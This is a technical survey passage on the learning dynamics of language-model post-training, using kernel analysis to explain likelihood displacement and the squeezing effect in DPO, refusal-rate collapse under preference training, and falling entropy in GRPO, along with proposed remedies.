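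Under sign descent, the influence of one prompt's update on another prompt is no longer symmetric. Suppose the two prompts in the three-token example have features $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.6. With $\eta = 0.1$, a sign step on the first prompt raises the trained token's logit on the second by 0.06, while a sign step on the second raises it on the first by 0.1. The influence also no longer depends on the size of $\mathcal{G}$, so in RLHF an update on a single answer has the same effect whether the advantage is 0.1 or 2.6. In a batch, the relative sizes still matter because the gradients are added before the optimizer takes the sign. Later in training, this kernel also fails. According to Malladi and colleagues, Littwin and Yang (2023) found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

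Over a long run, error comes from the second-order terms omitted at each step and from drift in the kernel. If training covers the same total distance in steps half as large, it takes twice as many steps, but each has a quarter of the second-order error, so the accumulated error is halved. Kernel drift does not shrink, because it depends on how far the parameters have moved in total. A lower learning rate therefore makes the formula more accurate at each step, but it does not make a kernel measured at the start of training more accurate for updates near the end.

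With a fixed data set, one can measure in advance how strongly the training answers influence another answer of interest, and hope that these values stay stable during training. In on-policy training, the policy generates the training answers, so the set of answers $\chi_u$ in the formula changes as the policy changes. The kernel values that matter at step 1,000 may belong to texts that the policy would almost never have produced at step 1. Ren and Sutherland's assumption is about a fixed $x_u$, so it doesn't cover this change even if it holds perfectly.

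### Changing data with a constant kernel

*Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) addresses part of this complication for temporal-difference learning, a different kind of reinforcement learning. In this method, a network learns the value $Q$ of each state and action by comparing its estimate with the reward received plus its own estimate for the next state. The data change during training because the agent keeps collecting new experience, and the targets change because they depend on the network.

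Their network has fully connected layers of infinite width. They prove that its kernel stays constant even when training switches from one batch of data to another. On batch $b$, with inputs $X_b$, the estimates follow

$$\frac{dQ_t(x)}{dt} = -\Theta(x, X_b)\,\big(Q_t(X_b) - \hat y_b\big)$$

where $\Theta$ is the constant kernel and $\hat y_b$ are targets computed from an earlier, frozen copy of the estimates. Each stretch has an exact solution, and joining the stretches gives the value function at any time. The final function still depends on the order and choice of the batches.

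The theorem therefore shows that, under its assumptions, a changing stream of data does not by itself change the kernel. It settles little else for language models, because it assumes an infinitely wide network with random initial weights, a squared-error loss with no softmax, and deterministic transitions. The experiments used a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door. They used the exact solution in place of a network, so they don't test whether a finite network would behave the same way. The closest counterpart in RLHF is the separate network that PPO uses to estimate its baseline. The theorem doesn't cover the policy's feedback loop, in which an update changes the probabilities of answers and the new probabilities determine which answers supply the next gradient.

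## Kernel analysis of preference pairs: why preferred answers can lose probability

In long DPO runs on a fixed data set, the preferred answer often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call the preferred answer's decline "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

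Some decline is no cause for alarm. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that DPO must lower the likelihood of preferred answers. It works if the preferred answers follow the reference model's own distribution, as they would after perfect supervised fine-tuning on them. Their average change in log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

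so any change to the model lowers it. But annotators select the preferred answers, which therefore need not follow the reference distribution, and DPO does raise them on some data sets. The argument also says nothing about where the lost probability goes.

### Two pushes in one update

Ren and Sutherland extend their one-step formula to DPO by giving each answer in the pair its own kernel term. Write $\chi_c$ and $\chi_r$ for the prompt followed by the chosen and by the rejected answer, and $\chi_o$ for any answer whose probability one wants to follow. At position $m$ of that answer,

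$$\big[\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o)\big]_m = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}_m(\chi_o)\Big(\sum_l \mathcal{K}_{ml}(\chi_o,\chi_c)\,\mathcal{G}^{+}_l - \sum_l \mathcal{K}_{ml}(\chi_o,\chi_r)\,\mathcal{G}^{-}_l\Big) + O(\eta^2)$$

$$\mathcal{G}^{+}_l = \beta w\,\big(\pi_l(\cdot \mid \chi_c) - e_{y_{c,l}}\big), \qquad \mathcal{G}^{-}_l = \beta w\,\big(\pi_l(\cdot \mid \chi_r) - e_{y_{r,l}}\big)$$

The first sum matches supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer, scaled by $\beta w$, and the second matches supervised fine-tuning on the rejected answer with the sign reversed.

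The factor $w = 1 - \sigma(h(y_c) - h(y_r))$ weakens both pushes as training separates the two answers, but it takes effect late. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap between the two log-ratios must widen by 20 for $w$ to fall from 0.5 to 0.12. By then, the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about 500 million.

The error on a chosen token shrinks as the model learns it, but the error on a rejected token grows as the token becomes less likely. The push on a rejected token's logit is therefore nearly at full strength when the model has almost stopped producing the token, and only $w$ limits it.

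If both answers are single tokens, they share one context, and the softmax terms cancel:

$$\mathcal{G}^{+} - \mathcal{G}^{-} = -\beta w\,(e_{y_c} - e_{y_r})$$

When each answer is a single token and the features are fixed, a DPO update raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen token must gain probability. Longer answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, DPO pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in contexts where it has no chosen token to push up.

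### The squeezing effect

To see what a downward push does alone, Ren and Sutherland study a classifier with fixed features and one trained layer. A step of size $s$ against output $y$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_j = s\,\big(p_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\big)$$

where $s$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. The logit of $y$ falls by $s(1 - p_y)$, and every other logit rises in proportion to its output's probability. With four outputs and $s = 1$, the result depends heavily on which output the step pushes down:

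| Output | Before | After pushing down the fourth | After pushing down the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

When the step pushes down the fourth output, the probability of the first rises by 0.083, although the fourth started with a probability of only 0.01. About nine tenths of the increase comes from the second and third outputs, neither of which was the rejected answer, and this is called the squeezing effect. Ren explains in his thesis that a model can make an output less likely either by lowering its logit or by enlarging the softmax denominator. Raising the largest logit by a given amount enlarges the denominator more than raising any other logit by the same amount.

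Ren and Sutherland prove that when a training step pushes down one output, that output loses probability and the most likely of the others gains. They also show that if the distribution is uniform, all the other outputs gain equally. Their remaining claims are trends. Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose, and squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked or the rejected output is rarer. Their summary also lists as guaranteed that the lost probability goes "largely" to the most likely output, but they don't prove this, and it is false in their own uniform case.

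For small steps, one line of algebra makes the trends exact. An output $i$ other than $y$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx s\,\Big(p_i + p_y - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

so it gains only if $p_i + p_y$ exceeds the sum of squares, which measures how peaked the distribution is. In the example the sum is 0.458. If the step pushes down the fourth output, another output needs a probability above 0.448 to gain, and only the first has that. If the step pushes down the first, every other output gains.

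This is why rejected answers sampled from the model itself should do less damage. The policy in the example would produce the first output in 60 of 100 samples and the fourth in only one. For small steps, the formula implies that if the rejected output is sampled from the policy, every output gains probability on average over the draws when a different output is rejected. The protection is partial, because rejecting the second output still lowers the probability of the third. It also fades if training makes many passes over the same pairs, because a rejected answer that was once likely becomes unlikely and training keeps pushing it down.

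In a language model, the squeezing happens at each token of the rejected answer, and Ren points out that the kernel can spread it to other answers. The preferred answer may then lose probability wherever its token isn't the most likely one. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) applies the same classifier calculation to GRPO, where the advantages set the sizes of several upward and downward pushes.

### What happened to the tracked answers

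Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 random preference pairs from each of two data sets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the same kinds of responses as in their supervised fine-tuning runs, including ChatGPT's rewordings of both answers in the pair.

During DPO, the rejected answer lost probability faster than its rewordings, while the chosen answer lost probability more slowly than its rewordings. Rewordings of the chosen answer also lost probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, although none of them were in the training data. This would be expected if the upward push on the chosen answer and the downward push on the rejected one spread to similar texts. Squeezing can explain why nearly everything lost probability, which this spreading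 does not.

To find where the lost probability went, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most likely token at each position, given the chosen answer up to that point. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90. The top tokens may not form an answer the model would write, because each is predicted from the chosen answer rather than from the previous top tokens. But the rise shows that the distribution became much more peaked, which they suggest could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

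The decline during DPO was also faster after ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning than after one. This fits the prediction that a more peaked starting distribution causes more squeezing, though longer fine-tuning also leaves the chosen answers with more probability to lose. The on-policy part of the theory remains untested here, because the training answers keep changing in on-policy DPO and the researchers found a fixed set of tracked answers unsuitable for studying it.

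### Training on the rejected answers first

If unlikely rejected answers cause the trouble, making them likely before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland therefore ran supervised fine-tuning for two epochs on both the chosen and the rejected answers, followed by ordinary DPO. The baseline used only the chosen answers in the first stage. Two language models judged which version gave the better replies:

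| Epochs of DPO | Wins for the new method, judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the new method did slightly worse, as expected of a model that had just learned to imitate the worse answers. After DPO, it did better, although the margin varied between judges. The tracked probabilities also changed as predicted. The probabilities of other answers fell more slowly, and the top tokens lost probability when DPO began because the rejected answer was now close to the peak of the distribution.

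The method depends on the rejected answers being reasonable replies, which Ren and Sutherland say is often the case. It seems poorly suited to preparing a model for pairs in which the rejected answer is dangerous.

### When the two answers are too similar

In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the preferred answer collapsed even where squeezing with fixed features can't occur. They trained models to say whether they agree with a statement, using one prompt and one-token answers. After an epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The probabilities below are averages, taken at the largest drop during training:

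| Model | Training pair | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | mainly spellings of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", spellings of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "Yes" |

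The last row is benign and the others are at least partly catastrophic. Researchers had previously attributed such failures to limited model capacity, long answers or large data sets, but none of these can explain a failure on one prompt with one-token answers.

Razin and colleagues attribute the preferred answer's loss of probability to the geometry of the output layer. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_v$. DPO on a one-token pair moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_c} - W_{y_r}$, so token $v$'s logit changes in proportion to $W_v \cdot (W_{y_c} - W_{y_r})$.

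Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the preferred answer "No" has the vector $(1, 0)$, the rejected answer "Never" has $(2, -1)$ and "Yes" has $(-1, 0)$. The first coordinate measures negation, which is stronger in "Never" than in "No". The preferred vector minus the rejected one is therefore $(-1, 1)$, which points away from negation. A step of 0.1 in this direction changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −0.1, −0.3 and +0.1. If their probabilities started at 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, they become 0.572, 0.078 and 0.350. The loss has fallen because the odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 6 to 7.3, but both answers have lost probability to "Yes".

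The token vectors also change during training, and this change always pushes the preferred token's probability up. Displacement occurs when the movement of $h$ pushes that probability down by more. The analysis assumes very small training steps and treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, which it is not in a real network.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). With $H_c$ and $H_r$ for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the chosen and the rejected answer,

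$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This score is closely related to the kernel formula, with the hidden embeddings as the output layer's features. It compares the kernel between the chosen and rejected answers with the kernel between the chosen answer and itself, and sets all the weights that come from $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ to one. Those weights were mostly positive in the models and data sets that Razin and colleagues checked.

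To test the measure, they sorted preference data by CHES and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the answers nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted the decline. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer tended to be longer than the preferred one, because nearly all inner products between embeddings are positive and a longer rejected answer adds more of them to the score. Length may therefore explain part of the unnormalized score's success in predicting the decline.

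### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues saw the practical danger when they tried to make two chat models refuse harmful requests more often. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, they sampled two answers from the model itself and preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. If both or neither refused, a reward model chose between them. Because the models already refused most requests, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

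The DPO training was meant only to teach the models to refuse, yet refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on test prompts were similar. Because the training had no other goal, a trade-off between safety and helpfulness doesn't explain these drops.

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals had the highest scores on a length-normalized version of CHES. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it, but the rate fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of the pairs. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less than the filter did.

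### Where the two explanations differ

In both explanations, the decline comes from pushing down the rejected answer, and the probability that answer loses need not go to the preferred one. They differ on which rejected answers cause the decline and where the probability goes. Ren and Sutherland attribute the decline to unlikely rejected answers, with the probability moving to whatever was already most likely. Razin and colleagues argue that it happens when the rejected answer resembles the preferred one, and that the probability moves to tokens in the direction of the difference between the two.

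The one-token experiments support the similarity account. With OLMo-1B, the preferred "No" started with a probability of 0.85. Squeezing should have raised that probability, because "No" was already the most likely token. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the upward push cancels the downward one when the contexts are identical. They maintain that squeezing dominates when the contexts differ enough, but they don't prove it for DPO. They see no contradiction between the two accounts and leave the combined analysis to later work.

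The safety result also shows that sampling pairs from the model being trained doesn't guarantee that preferred answers keep their probability. Under the squeezing account, these on-policy pairs should have been among the less risky ones. But a model's two answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, which makes them risky under the similarity account. In the same study, DPO raised the log-probability of preferred answers when other models had written the answers and people had labelled them. Under both accounts, the risk is lowest when the model could plausibly have written either answer and the two clearly differ in the respect that matters.

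### Which preferences the model learns first

Similarity between prompts also affects how fast DPO learns. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), an early analysis of DPO with fixed features, Im and Li considered prompts that each call for one of two opposite answers. They found that DPO learns a preference faster when it is more distinguishable, meaning that the features of the two groups of prompts lie further apart.

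The simplest case shows why. Let the answers be "yes" and "no", let half the prompts call for each, and write $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ for the two groups' average features. If only the output layer is trained, the first step raises the average log-odds of the correct answer by

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2$$

The model therefore initially learns a preference four times as fast when its groups lie twice as far apart. In a mixture of preferences, the model would learn the obvious ones first, and a short training run could end before it learned the subtle ones. The preferred answers don't lose probability in this setting, because both answers share one context and the features are fixed.

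### Limiting the push on rejected answers

Many variants of DPO reduce the negative gradient, often without being designed to. SLiC stops pushing the two answers apart once the gap between them exceeds a threshold. A method by Pal and colleagues strengthens the positive gradient about fiftyfold when an answer lies in a low-probability region. Ren and Sutherland also say that SPPO, a self-play method, has no large negative gradient, but its loss fits the rejected answer's log-ratio to a fixed negative target, so it does push the answer down at first. Unlike in DPO, the push shrinks to zero at the target.

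Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, make the push depend on how likely the rejected answer still is. Their method, cooling-weighted DPO, is for vision-language models, which answer in text about images. It multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by

$$\kappa = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_r) - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\bar\ell(y_r)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token, and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$ are settings. With a floor of −3 and $\tau = 1$, an answer that averages −5 keeps only 12% of its weight. DPO's own factor $w$ depends on the gap between the answers, so it can stay large for a rejected answer that the model would never write.

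In tests with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary DPO often put more than 80% of the probability on the top token, while the cooled version put about 50 to 60% on it. On COCO image captions, the full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with 136.9 for DPO and 136.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

The paper's ablations suggest that most of the improvement did not come from the cooling weight, although the abstract says it did. The score was still 141.5 with a constant weight, and the first stage alone, without any preference training, reached 140.7. That stage adds a constraint to supervised fine-tuning. According to the text, the constraint keeps rejected captions from becoming too unlikely, but the formula penalizes the model when they become too likely. The result therefore doesn't support Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which starts by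 raising the probability of rejected answers.

A different approach leaves the loss and the data alone and changes where the optimizer computes the gradient. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, again use the fixed-feature classifier. They split the error vector $p - e_y$ into components along the eigenvectors of the loss's second-derivative matrix with respect to the logits. For a component $e_k$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, one step gives

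$$e_k \leftarrow \big(1 - \eta\mu\,[\lambda_k + \tilde\rho\,\lambda_k^2]\big)\, e_k$$

up to terms of order $\eta^2$, where $\mu$ is the squared length of the feature vector. Plain gradient descent has $\tilde\rho = 0$. A downward push corresponds to a negative $\eta$, so the components grow, and they grow fastest where the curvature $\lambda_k$ is largest.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) adds the second term by taking the gradient at slightly shifted weights. If the shift has the right sign, it slows the growth most where the curvature is highest. Luo and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps, it also reduces the gain of the most likely wrong output. Their practical version shifts only the output layer's weights and increases training time by 2 to 3%. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, it raised the preferred answers' probability and kept the most likely answers from gaining.

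The quality gains are modest and depend on the size of the shift, $\rho$. With the best of the $\rho$ values tried, the win rate against the human-preferred answers rose from 56.4% to 60.5% for Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, and from 34.8% to 36.6% on a summarization task. A shift ten times larger lowered the summarization win rate to 29.9%.

Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT:

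| Method | Refusals on training prompts | Refusals on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| CHES filter | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| CHES filter with SAM | 93.2% | 87.7% |

Combining the two remedies worked best, which makes sense if they address different causes. But ordinary DPO lowered refusals on the training prompts by only 3.5 points here, compared with almost 26 in the original experiment, so this run is a weak test of whether SAM can prevent a severe collapse. The test percentages correspond to 65 prompts, of which the model trained using DPO with SAM refused three more than the model trained using DPO alone.

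## Kernel analysis of reward-driven training: why confidence rises

Reinforcement learning on a policy's own answers, like DPO, tends to make the policy's output distribution more peaked. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) traces this to how the output layer carries an update from one context to others.

### Two parts of the kernel

Write the logits as $z = W\phi$, where the feature vector $\phi$ is the hidden embedding of the text so far and the rows of the matrix $W$ are the token vectors. Tomihari calls $W$ the classifier. The kernel is a sum over all parameters, so it splits into a sum over the entries of $W$ and a sum over the parameters $\theta_\phi$ that produce the features. For an observed context $o$ and a trained context $u$, each consisting of a prompt and the answer so far,

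$$\mathcal{K}(o,u) = \underbrace{\langle\phi_o,\phi_u\rangle\, I}_{\text{representation part}} + \underbrace{W\,\frac{\partial\phi_o}{\partial\theta_\phi}\Big(\frac{\partial\phi_u}{\partial\theta_\phi}\Big)^{\top} W^\top}_{\text{gradient part}}$$

The representation part comes from training $W$. It is a multiple of the identity matrix, so a push on one token's logit in context $u$ moves only the same token's logit in context $o$. The three-token example in the section on single updates had only this part. The gradient part comes from training the layers below $W$, and through it a push on one token's logit can also move other tokens' logits.

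Suppose the policy samples token $y$ in context $u$ and the answer earns reward $r$. The representation part then changes the log-probabilities in context $o$ by

$$\eta\, r\,\langle\phi_o,\phi_u\rangle\,\big(d - (\pi_o\cdot d)\,\mathbf{1}\big), \qquad d = e_y - \pi_u$$

The entry of $d$ for the sampled token is $1 - \pi_u(y)$, which is positive, and every other entry is zero or negative. Subtracting the same number from all entries, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, keeps their order. So if the reward and the feature inner product are positive, the sampled token gains more log-probability than any other token, whatever context $o$ is about. For example, rewarding an answer about cooking that begins with "Sure" also makes the model more likely to begin an answer about tax law with "Sure".

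Tomihari concludes that this part of the update sharpens the distribution. The sampled token comes from the policy's own distribution, so it usually has a high probability already, and the update raises that probability further.

The argument depends on feature vectors pointing in broadly similar directions. Across 500 UltraFeedback prompts, the vectors' average cosine similarity was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B. The lowest values were 0.247 and 0.042, so no pair violated the assumption. But Tomihari computed these features at the end of the prompts, whereas the proposition covers every position in the answers. Qwen's similarities also varied widely (standard deviation 0.324), so an update on one prompt would affect some prompts strongly and others hardly at all.

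### Falling entropy in a Pythia run

To test the prediction, Tomihari fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on example answers and then trained it for six epochs with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts. The ArmoRM reward model scored eight answers to each prompt. The run used a KL penalty of 0.05 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$.

The entropy of the first answer token fell steadily over training. This token's distribution depends only on the prompt, so it is easy to compare between checkpoints. Whole answers to the same prompt also became more alike in meaning and style, and runs with RLOO showed the same pattern.

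Tomihari also drew $N$ answers from each model and kept each model's highest-reward answer. The trained model's lead over the fine-tuned starting model shrank as $N$ grew. This suggests that part of the reward gain came from more often giving answers that the starting model could already produce.

Tomihari also split the training data by reward and trained for one epoch on each half. First-token entropy was 1.516 for the high-reward data and 2.439 for the low-reward data. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to about 5 and 11 equally likely tokens. Tomihari attributes the overall fall in entropy to the high-reward data, but gives no entropies for the two groups before training, so responses to the high-reward prompts may already have had more predictable first tokens.

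The evidence on confidence comes from one policy model, since Qwen2.5-3B was used only in the similarity measurements. ArmoRM gives graded scores, like the reward model in RLHF, so the experiment is closer to human feedback than one with a right-or-wrong checker. But training used ArmoRM as the true reward, so we can't tell from this run how errors in a model of human judgement affect confidence.

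### What remains when rewards are centred

The sharpening argument assumes positive rewards, but many answers in these runs had zero or negative rewards. Tomihari shifted the rewards so that the starting policy's outputs averaged zero, and GRPO then subtracted each group's average. For an answer with a negative advantage, the proposition reverses, so the sampled token loses the most in every context.

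Positive rewards alone are not enough to produce a consistent first-order change; some answers must earn more than others. If every answer earned 1, with no baseline, a common token would often be pushed up because the policy sampled it, and pushed down when the policy sampled something else. These pushes cancel exactly on average, which is also why a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Multiplying by a kernel doesn't affect the cancellation. Sampling noise can still break ties, as in Geodesic's simulations.

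Which answers earn more then decides whether entropy rises or falls. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive the change in entropy $H$ at a single position for small on-policy updates. Averaged over the policy's samples, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta H] \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(A_v, S_v\big), \qquad S_v = \pi_v\,(H + \log \pi_v)$$

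The score $S_v$ is positive for tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$ and negative for rarer ones. Entropy therefore tends to fall when the likely tokens have the higher advantages, and to rise when the rarer tokens do. For three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the formula gives:

| Token that earns a reward of 1 | Expected change in entropy, divided by $\eta$ |
|---|---|
| The first (0.6) | −0.081 |
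| The second (0.3) | +0.057 |
| The third (0.1) | +0.024 |
| All three | 0 |

Subtracting the average reward as a baseline leaves these totals unchanged but changes which samples produce them. When only the first token is rewarded and there is no baseline, the entire fall of 0.081 comes from raising that token's probability. With the baseline, raising it contributes 0.032 and lowering the probabilities of the other two tokens contributes 0.048. Tomihari's explanation covers only the updates on rewarded tokens, which in this case account for 40% of the fall.

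The kernel still matters for how these changes spread. Let $A_u(v)$ be the average advantage of answers to prompt $u$ that begin with token $v$. Through the representation part, the first-token updates on $N$ prompts change the logit of $v$ on another prompt by

$$\Delta z_v(o) = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_u \langle\phi_o,\phi_u\rangle\,\pi_u(v)\,A_u(v)$$

The logit of a token that tends to begin better-than-average answers on many prompts therefore rises on nearly all of them, including prompts where the token doesn't help. If the token's effect on the reward differs from prompt to prompt, the contributions from different prompts partly cancel. Similar features can make confidence rise across many contexts at once, but only if the tokens that lead to higher reward were already likely, which the proposition doesn't guarantee.

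Wang and colleagues found evidence for this condition in GRPO runs on mathematics problems with an automatic checker. During training, the covariance mostly had the sign that lowers entropy. They attribute this to the model reaching correct answers through safe, high-probability tokens. In correct answers, entropy fell when they kept only the updates on tokens with positive scores and rose when they kept only those on tokens with negative scores. The effects were reversed in wrong answers. Dropping the updates on outlying tokens in wrong answers slowed the loss of entropy and raised accuracy on 500 held-out problems from 48.0% to 49.7% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and from 53.0% to 60.4% for one with 14 billion. These experiments don't establish that likely tokens also receive higher rewards from a reward model trained on human preferences.

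The fall in Pythia's entropy could also have a cause other than the representation part, since policies with separate logits concentrate too, even though their answers share no features. Tomihari also argues that the representation part distinguishes contexts too poorly for effective learning, so effective learning must rely on the gradient part. If the gradient part supplies most of the update, it could outweigh the effect described in the proposition, but the paper doesn't compare their sizes. Freezing $W$ would remove the representation part and show how much of the fall in entropy remains.

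### Training the output layer first

Tomihari tried the reverse, training $W$ and freezing everything else, because $W$ appears in the gradient part and improving it early might make later updates more useful. In ordinary GRPO training, $W$ also reached a given fraction of its final movement sooner than the other parameters did. The plot scales each group's final movement to 1, so it shows when each group of parameters moved but not which group contributed most.

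The method, classifier-first reinforcement learning, trains only $W$ for one epoch and then all the parameters as usual. The first stage barely raised the reward, which fits the theory, because only the representation part acts when the features are frozen. The reward then rose more, on average over three runs, in the first epoch of full training than in ordinary GRPO. This comparison leaves out the extra epoch spent on $W$, so the method speeds up the second stage but may not save training time overall.

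It is unclear why the method helps. In supervised fine-tuning, training the output layer first works partly by limiting later changes to the features, and it is accompanied by a much larger norm for the rows of $W$. Tomihari found neither effect here, as the features moved about as far as in ordinary GRPO and the average row norm stayed at 0.989.

The rows that changed most did differ. Ordinary GRPO mainly changed the rows of words such as "bringing" and "Several", while the classifier-first stage changed those of the end-of-text marker, "Supplementary" and "Ibid". Tomihari suggests that $W$ learns about document structure in the first stage. Another possible reason is that the optimizer, Adam, enlarges small but consistent gradients, so the rows of tokens that the policy almost never produces can move as far as those of common words.

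### The influence of single tokens in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, although a wrong answer may contain many correct steps. Ren therefore extends the one-step formula to individual tokens. Write $g_{o,m}$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token $m$ in a correct answer $o$, and $g_{n,l}$ for that of token $l$ in sampled answer $n$. To first order, one GRPO step changes the log-probability of the first token by

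$$\sum_{n,l}\eta_{n,l}\,\langle g_{o,m},\, g_{n,l}\rangle, \qquad \eta_{n,l} = \frac{\eta\, A_n\, c_{n,l}}{\sum_k |y_k|}$$

where $c_{n,l}$ is the token's probability ratio, as in PPO, and $|y_k|$ is the length of answer $k$. Ren calls the factor $\eta_{n,l}$ the equivalent learning rate. It is negative for tokens in wrong answers. If seven answers in a group of eight are correct, each has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has an advantage of −2.6, so its tokens get pushes seven times as strong, in the opposite direction. On a fresh batch $c_{n,l}$ is 1, and all tokens in an answer have the same equivalent learning rate. Their effects on the correct answer then differ only through the inner product.

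Computing this inner product for every pair of tokens would cost too much, so Ren replaces it with an influence score:

$$\alpha = \big(d_{o,m}\cdot d_{n,l}\big)\,\big(\phi_{o,m}\cdot\phi_{n,l}\big)$$

Here $d$ is again the sampled token's one-hot vector minus the predicted probabilities. The score is the inner product of the gradients with respect to $W$ alone, so it keeps the representation part of the kernel and leaves out the gradient part. A trainer can compute it from the model's ordinary outputs before any update. A token is harmful if its advantage times its score is negative, for example when a wrong answer and a correct one use the same word in a similar context.

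The score also depends on how certain the model is. Suppose both answers contain the same token and the vocabulary has only one alternative. The product $d_{o,m}\cdot d_{n,l}$ is 0.5 if the token has a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, but only 0.0002 if the probability is 0.99. Penalizing a shared token therefore does almost no harm if the model was nearly certain to write it, but much more if the alternative was equally likely.

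### Correct answers that barely gain

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) used this analysis to study what they call lazy likelihood displacement, in which training lowers a correct answer's log-probability or raises it by no more than a small chosen amount.

Researchers sampled eight answers to each of a set of mathematics questions and kept the questions with both correct and wrong answers. For each question, they restored the original model, made one GRPO update and measured the average change in log-probability of the correct answers. The correct answers to many questions became less likely with DeepSeek-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and barely more likely with two small Qwen models. When the researchers repeated the update without the terms that penalize wrong answers, the gains were usually much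 larger, sometimes several times as large.

The policy had just written all these answers, so the result shows that on-policy sampling doesn't prevent the problem. Ren mentions that this kind of test used an enlarged learning rate to make the changes visible, so an ordinary step may have a weaker effect.

The smallest gains occurred on questions whose wrong answers were nearly correct. One question asked how many primes below 30 are odd. A wrong answer used the right method but missed 29, so it gave 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalized the whole answer, and the highest influence scores were on words such as "prime", "odd" and "intersection", which the correct answer also needs. A per-question score, which also subtracts the help that correct answers give one another, identified five of the ten questions with the smallest gains for DeepSeek-1.5B and six of ten for a Qwen model, compared with about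 two expected by chance.

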